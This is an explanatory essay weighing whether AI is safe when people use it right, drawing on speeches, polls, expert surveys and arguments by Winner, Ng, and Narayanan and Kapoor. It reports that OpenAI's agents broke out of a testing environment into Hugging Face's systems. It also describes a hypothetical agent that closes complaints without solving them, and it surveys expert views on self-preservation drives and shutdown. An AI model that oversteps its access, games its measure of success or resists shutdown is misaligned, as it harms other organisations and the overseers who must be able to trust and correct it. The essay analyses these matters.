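# Is AI safe if people use it right? The case for treating AI as a tool, and the evidence for and against it

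## What the claim "AI is safe if used right" says

Artificial intelligence (AI) broadly refers to computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as answering questions, writing text and software, or carrying out whole tasks on a computer. Many politicians, company heads and ordinary users see these systems as tools or partners, and attribute their dangers to people who misuse them. They expect little harm if decent people have the technology and learn to use it well. Others argue that a capable system can do harm even when all its users mean well and are careful. If the first group is right, safety is mostly a matter for schools, workplace rules and criminal law, but if the second is right, it depends far more on how companies build the systems.

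### The claim in public

JD Vance, the vice president of the United States, made the claim by comparing AI to a sword at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought for American independence. Such weapons, he said, are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He then included AI among the other things that people might think dangerous, and warned his audience against holding back. He allowed that concerns about safety would not "go out the window", but his comparison attributes all of the danger to the user, since a sword does nothing until somebody picks it up. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who oversees NATO's modernisation,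 took a different view in Paris. He said that people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything", as Adamson and Madhani reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the…’* (2025).

The technology journalist Carl Franzen makes a newer version of the claim in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), written after several weeks of public warnings from AI researchers and executives. He fears AI itself less than he fears "my fellow humans using AI to kill and harm one another". He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people would have other powerful AI systems on their side if he is wrong. Neither reason has much to do with users. Franzen has moved away from Vance's picture of AI as a sword, which cannot value anyone's existence,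 and is predicting what a very capable system would want.

The best-known phrase in this debate is probably Sam Altman's "a tool, not a creature". Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used it in May 2023 to describe GPT-4, then the company's newest model, to a Senate subcommittee. He added that people have "a great deal of control over" it. The transcript, Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*, shows that he was answering a question about jobs. When reporters asked him afterwards how soon AI might become self-aware, he repeated the phrase, explaining that it is "so tempting to anthropomorphize it", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*. He was therefore responding to worries about mass unemployment and machine consciousness. The phrase doesn't settle whether a system with no consciousness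 could slip out of its users' control.

On 23 September 2026, Altman told the United Nations Security Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) paraphrased him as warning that AI could make decisions people can no longer understand or control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered at the same meeting that such worries were no reason to pause development.

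Altman may not have changed his mind. In 2023 he was talking about GPT-4 "and other systems like it", and he told the same senators that the landscape would change with very powerful systems and that the technology could "go quite wrong". A person can consistently believe that the 2023 model was a tool and that some later system will not be. But the reassurance about the 2023 model does not carry over to that later system, although people who quote the phrase today often use it that way.

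### Tools, partners and agents

"Tool" and "partner" cover very different arrangements between a person and a machine. One office task, paying a month's supplier invoices, can illustrate this.

A bookkeeper types each amount into a calculator and reads off the total. The calculator is a tool, which is something that has no aims of its own and does only what its user directs, step by step. Using it correctly means pressing the right keys, and anyone can check the result by redoing the sum.

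Now the bookkeeper gives the invoices to a drafting assistant, a chatbot that reads documents, and asks for a summary and a letter about a late delivery. The assistant chooses the wording. It may also point out, without being asked, that one supplier has billed twice. This makes it a partner, meaning a system that shares a task with a person and takes initiative within it while staying under that person's direction. Christina Montgomery of IBM used this language at the 2023 hearing when she spoke of preparing workers for "partnering with AI technologies". Correct use now includes reading the letter before sending it and knowing enough about the business to spot a mistake.

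In the third arrangement, the company connects an AI system to its email, accounting software and bank, and tells it to pay the suppliers and sort out any discrepancies. The system opens the invoices, compares them with orders, writes to suppliers, answers their replies and makes the payments. A system that is given a goal and then chooses and carries out many actions by itself is called an AI agent. It may take several hundred steps before the bookkeeper checks on it again, and some of those steps, such as a bank transfer to a fraudster, are hard to undo. Correct use now depends on how the person words the goal, how much access the company grants and what the company monitors.

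The same model can serve in the last two arrangements. The difference is largely what people connect it to and how long they let it run unsupervised. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described an early example in his testimony at the hearing where Altman called GPT-4 a tool. Soon after GPT-4 came out, outsiders had developed AutoGPT, a program with direct access to the internet and the ability to write source code. Three years later, according to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken out of a testing environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

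### How developers train a system

Current AI systems get most of their behaviour from training, whereas a calculator's designers decide what every key does. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, which at first produces gibberish. The network reads enormous amounts of text and repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word. After each prediction, a training program compares it with the real text and shifts the numbers slightly to make the right fragment more likely. After a great many repetitions, the network can continue almost any text sensibly. People or automatic checks then score the system's answers and actions, and the training program shifts the numbers towards whatever scored well. The developers choose the data, the scoring and the training procedure, and they can add written instructions and filters afterwards. But nobody writes a line for what the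 system should do when a supplier's bank details have changed since last month, so if it stops and asks, that is because training happened to produce that habit.

HSToday, a publication on homeland security, similarly says that such systems develop their own strategies for reaching objectives, and that the objective may be badly specified, or the system may learn it wrongly or pursue it in unexpected ways. Marcus told the senators that "even their makers don't entirely understand how they work". This does not prove the systems dangerous, because thorough testing can justify confidence in a system that nobody fully understands. But it affects what "used right" can mean, because an AI developer, unlike a sword maker, cannot tell the buyer everything the product will do, only how it behaved in the situations that somebody thought to test.

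### Four ways for harm to come about

For a long time, people working on AI policy divided its dangers into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that these categories leave out a good deal, and added a structural perspective. Later writers have also treated misalignment as a separate category, making four kinds of harm.

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, even one that works perfectly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of deepfakes, which are realistic but synthetic pictures, video or audio. A criminal can use them for automated phishing.

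An accident is unintended harm caused by an error by the system or the people who run it. A standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) stressed that machine learning can be fragile, and that even advanced systems can fail unpredictably and may cripple the larger systems around them.

A system is misaligned when it pursues something its developers and users did not want, although it is able to do what they want. Suppose a company trains a customer-service agent by counting the complaints it closes, and the agent learns to close complaints without solving them, even though it could have solved them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include this under accidents, which cover every harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat misalignment separately because it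 can arise "despite good human intentions". The distinction matters for any forecast because greater skill does not by itself fix misalignment. Better eyesight would have helped the car, but a more skilled agent might only become better at closing complaints.

Structural risk is the risk of harm from many actors' separate uses of a technology interacting, with no single use at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped to turn a crisis in which governments made largely defensive decisions into a world war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if that reading is correct, they contributed to immense damage while working as their builders intended.

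Real cases seldom fit just one definition. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as something that makes the other risks worse rather than as a separate category, and they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the comments on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one person placed harm from negligence between accident and misuse, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

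### Four statements that evidence can test

"AI is safe if used right" sounds like one claim. It combines at least four:

1. Harm needs a malicious or careless user.
2. Ordinary people can learn correct use and keep to it.
3. Correct use stays sufficient as systems grow more capable.
4. Many correct uses add up to a good result.

The popular claim requires all of these statements to be true, but some can be true while others are false. For instance, careless people might cause every harm, and most people might become careless after a month. Statement 1 would then be true, but that would not make people much safer.

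A case would count against the first statement if the user gave a harmless instruction and took reasonable care, and the system still did damage. One solid case is enough to refute the word "needs", though we would learn little from it about how often such things happen. With hindsight, an investigator of any mishap can find a setting that somebody should have changed, and if that alone makes the user careless, no case will ever count. A fair test has to fix the standard of care beforehand, based on what a competent person could have known and done at the time.

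Vance relied on the second statement in his Paris speech when he promised that American schools would teach students "how to supervise" AI tools. Altman relied on it in 2023 when he said that users are sophisticated and know they must check the models' answers, though in the same answer he worried that people would do less of their own thinking as the models improved. Evidence against the statement would be that people who have been trained and warned still accept wrong answers, or that they check carefully in the first week but hardly at all in the tenth. A study that tests people only once, on the day of their training, cannot settle the question, because the statement also covers whether people keep using AI correctly.

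The third statement is about a trend, so testing a single model cannot confirm it. The useful comparison is between successive models given the same tasks, instructions and supervision. The statement gains support if unwanted actions become rarer and stay easy to catch. It loses support if they become more serious, or if careful people can no longer tell a good result from a bad one. The number of failures can rise even as the error rate falls. If a new model goes wrong half as often per task but people give it ten times as many tasks, they will see five times as many failures.

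A harm counts against the fourth statement only if it remains after every party has followed the rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe sketch one that involves nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state with purely defensive motives might fear losing that ability and escalate first in a crisis, possibly in a war that involved no AI systems at all. They present this as a possibility to examine, and it has not happened. Their more ordinary candidates are monopolies, job displacement and the erosion of privacy. Such problems are structural because the risk stays about the same if only one actor changes its behaviour. That also makes the fourth statement the hardest of the four to test, because testing it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the technology.

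### Who has to use it right

The phrase "used right" leaves open who is using the AI. At least three parties are involved: the user, who gives the instructions; the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work; and the developer, the company that trains it. Suppose the agent that pays the invoices sends money to a fraudster who has forged a bill. The bookkeeper's request was sensible. Her employer gave the agent access to the bank with no spending limit. The developer may have trained it to finish tasks quickly and rewarded it too little for stopping to ask. It is unclear which of them used AI wrongly.

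Public statements of the claim vary in which of these parties they hold responsible. Franzen fears AI that other humans have "misused, trained, and sent off" on destructive missions, which doesn't separate the user from the developer. In Paris, Vance spoke of the hands that hold the weapon. By September 2026, according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*, he was telling AI companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He resists new regulation in both versions, but he has moved the duty of care from the buyer to the maker. Altman's remedy at the United Nations also depends on the makers. According to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*, a Romanian report of the speech, he insisted that techniques for alignment and safety must advance at least as fast as the models' capabilities.

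The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in 2018 shows how much depends on which party the claim refers to. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that commentators first blamed the car's vision, but investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had deliberately disabled the brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. One can call this a case of people using AI wrongly, but those people worked for the company that was developing the self-driving system, and careful behavior on the road would not have protected anyone from their decision.

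If "used right" covers everyone, including the developer, and includes training the system correctly, the claim becomes nearly true by definition. If the developers trained the system to do what people want, the deployer connected it sensibly and the user asked for something reasonable, there is little left to go wrong apart from the structural risks. When harm does occur, someone must have failed, so hardly any observation could count against the claim. The claim also tacitly assumes that a correct way to train the system exists and that the developers know it. Similarly, a bridge is safe if its engineers designed it properly and its builders used sound steel, but knowing this doesn't help a driver judge whether the bridge she is crossing is safe.

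The narrower form of the claim is that the good sense of users and their employers is enough to prevent serious harm from an AI system as the developer delivered it. Only this form reassures users, and it can turn out to be false. People who repeat the old argument that technology is neutral usually need this narrower claim to be true.

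## Surveys of how the public and experts see AI

In June 2025 the polling company Gallup asked American adults a question very close to this dispute. According to Gallup's *AI*, 49% said AI was merely the latest in a long series of advances, one that people "will learn to use" to benefit themselves and society. Another 49% said it was "very different" from earlier technologies and a threat to humans and society.

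The phrase "learn to use" is nearly Vance's position, but each answer combines two opinions. Neither fits someone who thinks AI is unlike anything before it and expects it to do enormous good. The answers also don't specify where the harm would come from. A person whose only fear is fraudsters with voice-cloning software might well choose "very different", despite agreeing with Vance that the danger comes from the people using the technology. The 49% share for "latest advance" is therefore only a rough guide to how many people believe that AI is safe if used right.

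### Why daily users are calmer

Answers hardly varied by age or gender, but they varied widely by use of AI. Among daily users of generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce new text, images or music), 71% chose "latest advance", compared with 35% of people who never use it. The gap between users and non-users was smaller for voice assistants (27 points) and for robot vacuums and film recommendations (about 20 points).

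People who already like technology are more likely to take up ChatGPT, and those who distrust it stay away. In the same poll, 64% planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible. This selection could produce the whole gap without anybody changing their mind, so the gap doesn't show that people who know AI have found out there is nothing to fear. Experience could also produce the gap, if using a chatbot reassures people, and the two could work together. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which drew on more than 10,000 interviews, found the same pattern, with 72% of daily users calling AI a good thing, against 22% of people who don't use it in their personal lives. Civiqs acknowledges that polling cannot show whether use causes liking, liking causes use, or something else causes both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give AI to a random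 half of a group of non-users and compare the two halves some months later.

Even if experience did explain everything, daily users could still be wrong. They learn how often a chatbot gets a recipe or a spreadsheet formula wrong, which is useful, but almost nothing about a failure that happens once in ten million sessions, or about an agent with access to a company's bank account. They learn nothing about next year's systems. Similarly, someone who has driven to work for twenty years without a crash knows a lot about driving but little about the national death rate. People who never use AI, some of whom base their views on films, are no better placed to judge these risks.

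### More use, less approval

Gallup suggested in 2025 that "as usage expands, acceptance may follow". Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had slightly changed the question's wording. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one.

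Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a yearly survey with Bentley University, also found that the share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in one year. More people also called themselves knowledgeable about AI, 70% compared with 64% in 2024. The 39% is almost the same as in 2023, so the rise is a return to earlier suspicion. It was sharpest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. Young people are among the heaviest users of chatbots, and they were the most pessimistic age group in Pew's survey too.

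So acceptance did not follow, at least not in that year. Using AI may still make an individual more comfortable with it. Non-users remained more hostile in March 2026, when YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI used, but had never used it themselves, expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all Americans. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, described in the Greek outlet Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, found a smaller gap in April, with 46% of weekly users fearing that AI would damage politics, against 55% of people who never use it. Using AI may reassure each new user slightly, while news about jobs or accidents may worry everybody.

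The mix of people who use AI is probably changing too. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 31% of employed adults say their job requires AI. Workers who use AI because their manager insists on it have not chosen it because they like it. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the survey, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things."

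### What people are afraid of

None of these figures shows whether people fear AI itself or the people who use it. Civiqs came closer to showing this by asking 4,565 people to describe in their own words how AI is unsafe. Its staff, with help from AI, sorted each answer by the concern the person expressed most strongly, and left out people who said AI was not unsafe or were unsure.

| Main concern | Share of answers |
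|---|---|
| False information and mistakes | 21% |
| Malicious use by bad actors | 14% |
| Too little control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Lost jobs and economic harm | 9% |
| Deepfakes and impersonation | 8% |
| AI acting autonomously | 8% |

The 12% who named control mostly meant that nobody supervises the companies properly. Only 8% gave a machine escaping human control as their main fear, and many of them mentioned the *Terminator* films. If deepfakes count as misuse, 22% named some form of misuse, about as many as named inaccuracy. One respondent made the popular claim directly, calling the technology benign and blaming "humans with bad intentions". But most answers concern problems that good intentions alone would not prevent, such as chatbots making things up or people losing their jobs.

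People answered quite differently when pollsters named the dangers for them. In mid-September 2026, after a summer of public warnings and incidents, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned that AI might threaten human survival, though Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm.

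Misuse is the more common fear in both polls, as Vance or Franzen would expect. But in the CBS poll a majority reported each fear, so many people must hold both. Gallup's poll could not show this overlap because respondents had to choose between two answers.

The public doesn't want to leave the matter to users alone, either. In a survey of 3,975 adults in late 2024, Gallup (2025) found that 55% accept "a lot" of personal responsibility for using AI responsibly and another 32% accept some. But 88% held the government at least partly responsible for reducing the harm from false information spread with AI, and most people assigned businesses and government equal responsibility for protecting personal data. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight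 in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

### Tool, brain, assistant, friend

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, studied how Americans see AI by asking them to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." They gathered 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Software represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and grouped answers with similar numbers. The researchers then merged these groups by hand into 20 common metaphors.

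Tools such as calculators, engines and Swiss Army knives made up 10% of the answers, brains 10%, assistants 8% and friends 2%. The tool group is rather narrow, because search engines (9%), computers (7%) and libraries (5%) also do nothing until someone uses them. With those added, about 31% of the answers described a passive instrument. About 13% described assistants, teachers or friends, which are closer to what this report calls a partner.

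Over the period, descriptions became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer. To measure human-likeness, the researchers had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "she is a teacher" is likelier than "it is a teacher". The 34% is a relative rise in the share of answers that passed this test. For example, a share that went from 20% to 27% would have risen by about that much. For warmth, the software measured how close each answer was to words that people associate with warm or cold characters, on a scale from −1 to 1. Average scores were only slightly above zero, so a 41% rise is a small movement on that scale. Competence scores fell by 8%, so Americans were apparently coming to see AI as friendlier but no cleverer.

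The study is dated because it ended in August 2024, and its respondents had in mind the chatbots and image generators of the time, not agents that work through hundreds of steps unsupervised. It also can't show whether a metaphor changes anyone's attitude. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and people who compared it to a god or a brain trusted it more, but they may have chosen those metaphors because of how much they already trusted AI.

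Experiments can settle that kind of question, because researchers decide at random who gets which word. Cheng and colleagues cite well-known experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" infecting their city favoured rehabilitation more than people who read about it as a "beast" preying on the city. They also cite earlier work in which people preferred AI systems whose descriptions signalled lower competence. By analogy, the word "tool" might direct blame and regulation towards users, and "agent" towards developers. This is a guess, since attitudes to punishment and to software may not respond to wording in the same way. To test it directly, researchers could describe the same accident to everyone, call the system a tool, a partner or an agent at random, and ask who was at fault.

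This possibility matters for reading ordinary polls. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and a third disagreed. Before answering questions about generative AI, respondents read a description that called it "a tool". Everyone read the same description, so the survey can't show how much the word raised the 41.5%. In the same survey, 65% agreed that these systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. That seems inconsistent with seeing them as tools, though some respondents may have been thinking of the companies.

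Another of their questions, about wrong answers, comes closer to the claim that AI does harm only when a user is malicious or careless. Just 15% of the Americans surveyed agreed that AI makes things up only "when someone uses it in a bad way", while 49% disagreed and the rest took no side.

### Experts divide too

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls the views of AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. People in the first cluster tended to think that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People in the second expected advanced systems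 to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

Among respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, 35% that we can always turn them off, and 51% that self-preservation drives will emerge. The two clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. For example, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

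Field also tested how well people knew AI safety terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to keep running and to gain resources. The survey's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results contradict this. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% believed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

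Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is thin. Researchers who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the concern may come before the knowledge. Knowing about instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated with rejecting the view that risks are overstated (0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers). Field randomly assigned each participant a short text, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk, and found no clear difference in how their opinions changed. The texts took only a few minutes to read, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings would probably have had some effect.

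The sample also makes it unwise to treat the percentages as the opinion of the whole profession. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to do so. Only about one in ten respondents worked on AI safety, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

Gallup found that the members of the public who use AI most are the least worried about it. Field found nearly the opposite pattern among experts, where those who knew most about safety research were the most worried, and they knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Both sides can therefore claim that the people who know AI best agree with them, but selection effects weaken both claims in the same way.

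### Concern is not a measurement of risk

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were "concerned" about a threat to human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance at 2% may be very concerned and still not call the risk high. The ABC poll also found that 73% see a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems", a phrase that covers both a criminal using a chatbot and an AI agent that breaks in by itself.

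Answers also vary with political party and age, which have no bearing on how dangerous the systems are. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans, although both groups live with the same products. Young people are the most pessimistic in the United States. But in Russia, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 68% of people over 60 thought fears of AI escaping human control were justified, against 49% of those under 30.

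Polls like these are good evidence of what voters will support and which words alarm them. They can't establish how likely a disaster is, and neither can surveys of specialists. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, puts it near zero. Averaging the two would give roughly 50%, a figure that neither man believes and that can't be checked against past catastrophes.

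## Arguments that the risk lies in how people use AI

People who believe AI is safe in good hands mostly give three reasons: man-made objects are neither good nor bad in themselves, safety is a property of applications rather than of the underlying technology, and developers can choose to build tools instead of agents. These arguments do not fully support one another, because anyone who urges developers to build tools accepts that AI could be something else.

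### Neutral artefacts and guilty people

The neutrality argument starts from the fact that artefacts have no aims. Only someone with aims can deserve praise or blame, so if a man breaks a window with a hammer, we blame the man. AI is also an artefact, so its users deserve the praise or blame for its effects, and the way to prevent harm is to educate careless users and punish malicious ones.

American opponents of gun control argue the same way with the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." They are right about guilt, since courts try the shooter and not the gun. But they use the slogan to oppose restrictions on guns, which is a separate question. If one attacker has a knife and another, equally angry, has a rifle, they may be equally guilty, but the one with the rifle will probably kill more people. The manufacturer's work also matters, because a pistol that fires when dropped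 can kill without anyone aiming it.

Comparing AI to guns is unfair in one respect. Gunsmiths design guns to wound, whereas most people use chatbots for things like letters and homework, so restrictions on AI would burden innocent users far more. That is a reason to be careful about restrictions, but it doesn't show that AI is harmless when people use it well.

The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the idea that artefacts are neutral in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His most famous example is a group of road bridges on Long Island. The planner Robert Moses allegedly had them built too low for buses to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from his parks and beaches. Later scholars disputed the story, partly because buses were not allowed on those roads anyway.

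Winner's tomato harvester is a better example. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picked tomatoes in a single pass, and breeders supplied tougher, less tasty tomatoes to suit it. Only large farms could afford the machine. According to Winner, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. He found no plot behind this, and the farmers were using the harvester correctly.

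Pope Leo XIV raised a similar objection in May 2026 in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter on Catholic teaching). He argued that people must examine a system's design as well as whether people use it for good or bad ends. According to a commentary published by the American Social Science Research Council, the idea that designers build their priorities into a technology is already common in debates on AI ethics. For example, a company decides which requests its chatbot should refuse, how much it should flatter people and how hard it should try to keep them talking. As a result, two users with the same intentions can get different treatment from two companies' chatbots.

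Defenders of neutrality can best reply by granting all this and pointing out that people are still behind every case. Moses, if the story is true, chose low bridges. Engineers and large growers chose the harvester, and developers chose what the chatbot should refuse. On this view, an artefact's only purposes are those of its makers, so people still deserve the praise or blame.

This reply probably successfully defends the claim about blame, but it holds designers responsible too, while the popular claim is about users. It also assumes that the designers chose the harmful feature. Moses would have known how low his bridges were, but the developers of a trained system may not know about a habit that training has produced, let alone have chosen it. They can still be negligent if they didn't test the system well enough, but better intentions would not have helped them much. And if training can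 give a system something like aims of its own, as people who worry about misalignment believe, then the argument's opening premise fails as well.

### Laptops and aeroplanes

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a more careful argument in the week of Vance's Paris speech. *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025) compares AI safety to "laptop safety". People can do good or terrible things with a laptop, but Ng does not regard laptops as intrinsically safe or unsafe. He argues that AI is also a general-purpose technology, and that whether it does harm depends on how someone applies it. He concludes that people should stop trying to make AI safe and concentrate on eliminating harmful applications.

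Ng makes an exception for some aeroplanes, which have a large chance of mishap "even in the hands of an attentive and skilled pilot" because of faults in their construction. So the argument depends on whether AI is more like a laptop or such an aeroplane, and Ng's only reason for choosing the laptop is that AI has many uses. But having many uses doesn't make laptops safe. "Laptop safety" sounds silly mainly because manufacturers now make laptops fairly safe. In 2006 Dell recalled about four million laptop batteries because some of them could catch fire, and no owner could have prevented that by running better software.

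A component can also be unsafe before anyone has applied it to anything. Airlines want to know that an aircraft engine works, for example, even though an engine is not an application. Many companies build their products on the same few AI models, and *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) points out that a failure in one widely deployed model reaches every agent built on it. It makes more sense to check the model itself than to leave hundreds of companies to find the same fault separately.

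Ng is right that how dangerous a model is depends greatly on what people connect it to, such as the bank account in the invoice example. But even he does not leave safety to users. His list of harmful applications includes unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive products, which are the fault of the people who build and sell them, and he describes a duty not to build unsafe applications. Seventeen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he also dismissed the fears discussed at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England as science fiction.

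### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a much fuller case for dealing with AI's risks where people use it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but still count as "normal" in their sense, and reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They intend the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. A reader can accept the description without the prediction, and Altman's remark about GPT-4 likewise did not cover later systems.

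The essay's title invites misunderstanding, and a reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell expects "constructive misinterpretation" of it. The reviewer adds that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. So the essay doesn't support politicians who want to leave everything to users.

The essay's central distinction is between capability, which is what a system can do, for instance in an exam, and power, which is the ability to change the world. A model may have the capability to run a power station, but it cannot run one until people give it the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the important question is how much power people hand over, and that society can decide this separately from how capable the models become.

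Narayanan and Kapoor expect enough time to make that decision, based on the history of technology. They separate invention (new methods), innovation (products that use the methods) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives an example from software, where language models are the invention, a code editor that uses one is the product, and diffusion begins when individuals make simple apps with it. Diffusion is usually the slow part. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to rebuild their factories around it. In fields where mistakes cost lives, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail technical ability by decades, because hospitals, regulators and insurers move slowly. Widespread chatbot use (49% of Americans) doesn't refute this, because asking for a recipe, for example,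 gives a system no power.

Slow adoption only helps if people use the time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to build defences where harm would occur, and give phishing as an example. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reliably show whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. If developers train a model to refuse such requests, they annoy the marketer, and the fraudster rewords the request or finds another model. A spam filter can examine the finished email, its sender and its links, and it works equally well against fraudsters who write their own emails or use a model without safeguards.

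This argument is persuasive for phishing, where defenders have had decades of practice and can survive a few mistakes, but less so for biological weapons. The defenses outside the model would be checks on synthetic DNA orders, disease surveillance and vaccines, all of which are slow or incomplete, and one failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. For such risks, restrictions on the model may be worth having even if some people get around them.

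The 2025 essay argued that people can keep control of a machine in many ways besides giving it the right goals or approving every step. Engineers already limit which files a program can open, record what it does, audit it, and install circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment speculative. They thought a system that badly misread its instructions would fail at minor tasks first, so nobody would trust it with important ones.

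*ai is not normal technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of reasoning from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is normal". It argues that impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. This is a fair point about logic, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can hold without AI resembling electricity in every way, as long as adoption in dangerous areas stays slow enough for defences to keep up, including after the first few years. The history of electricity is rather weak evidence that it will.

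The deeper disagreement is about how AI would gain power. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asking in November 2026: "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Narayanan and Kapoor would ask who gave those entities their power. Refusing to hand over power is enough only if a capable agent can't acquire power that nobody meant to give it.

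### What the defenders changed after the summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents gained some power of this kind when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two months later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) defended their position and listed some mistakes.

They regard the incidents as mainly a failure of security. They argue that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately and that existing methods would have prevented the break-in. They would rather identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each than treat every rogue agent as the start of a catastrophe. They would also spend additional money on control before alignment. Control means limiting what a system can do and monitoring it, even if it is misaligned.

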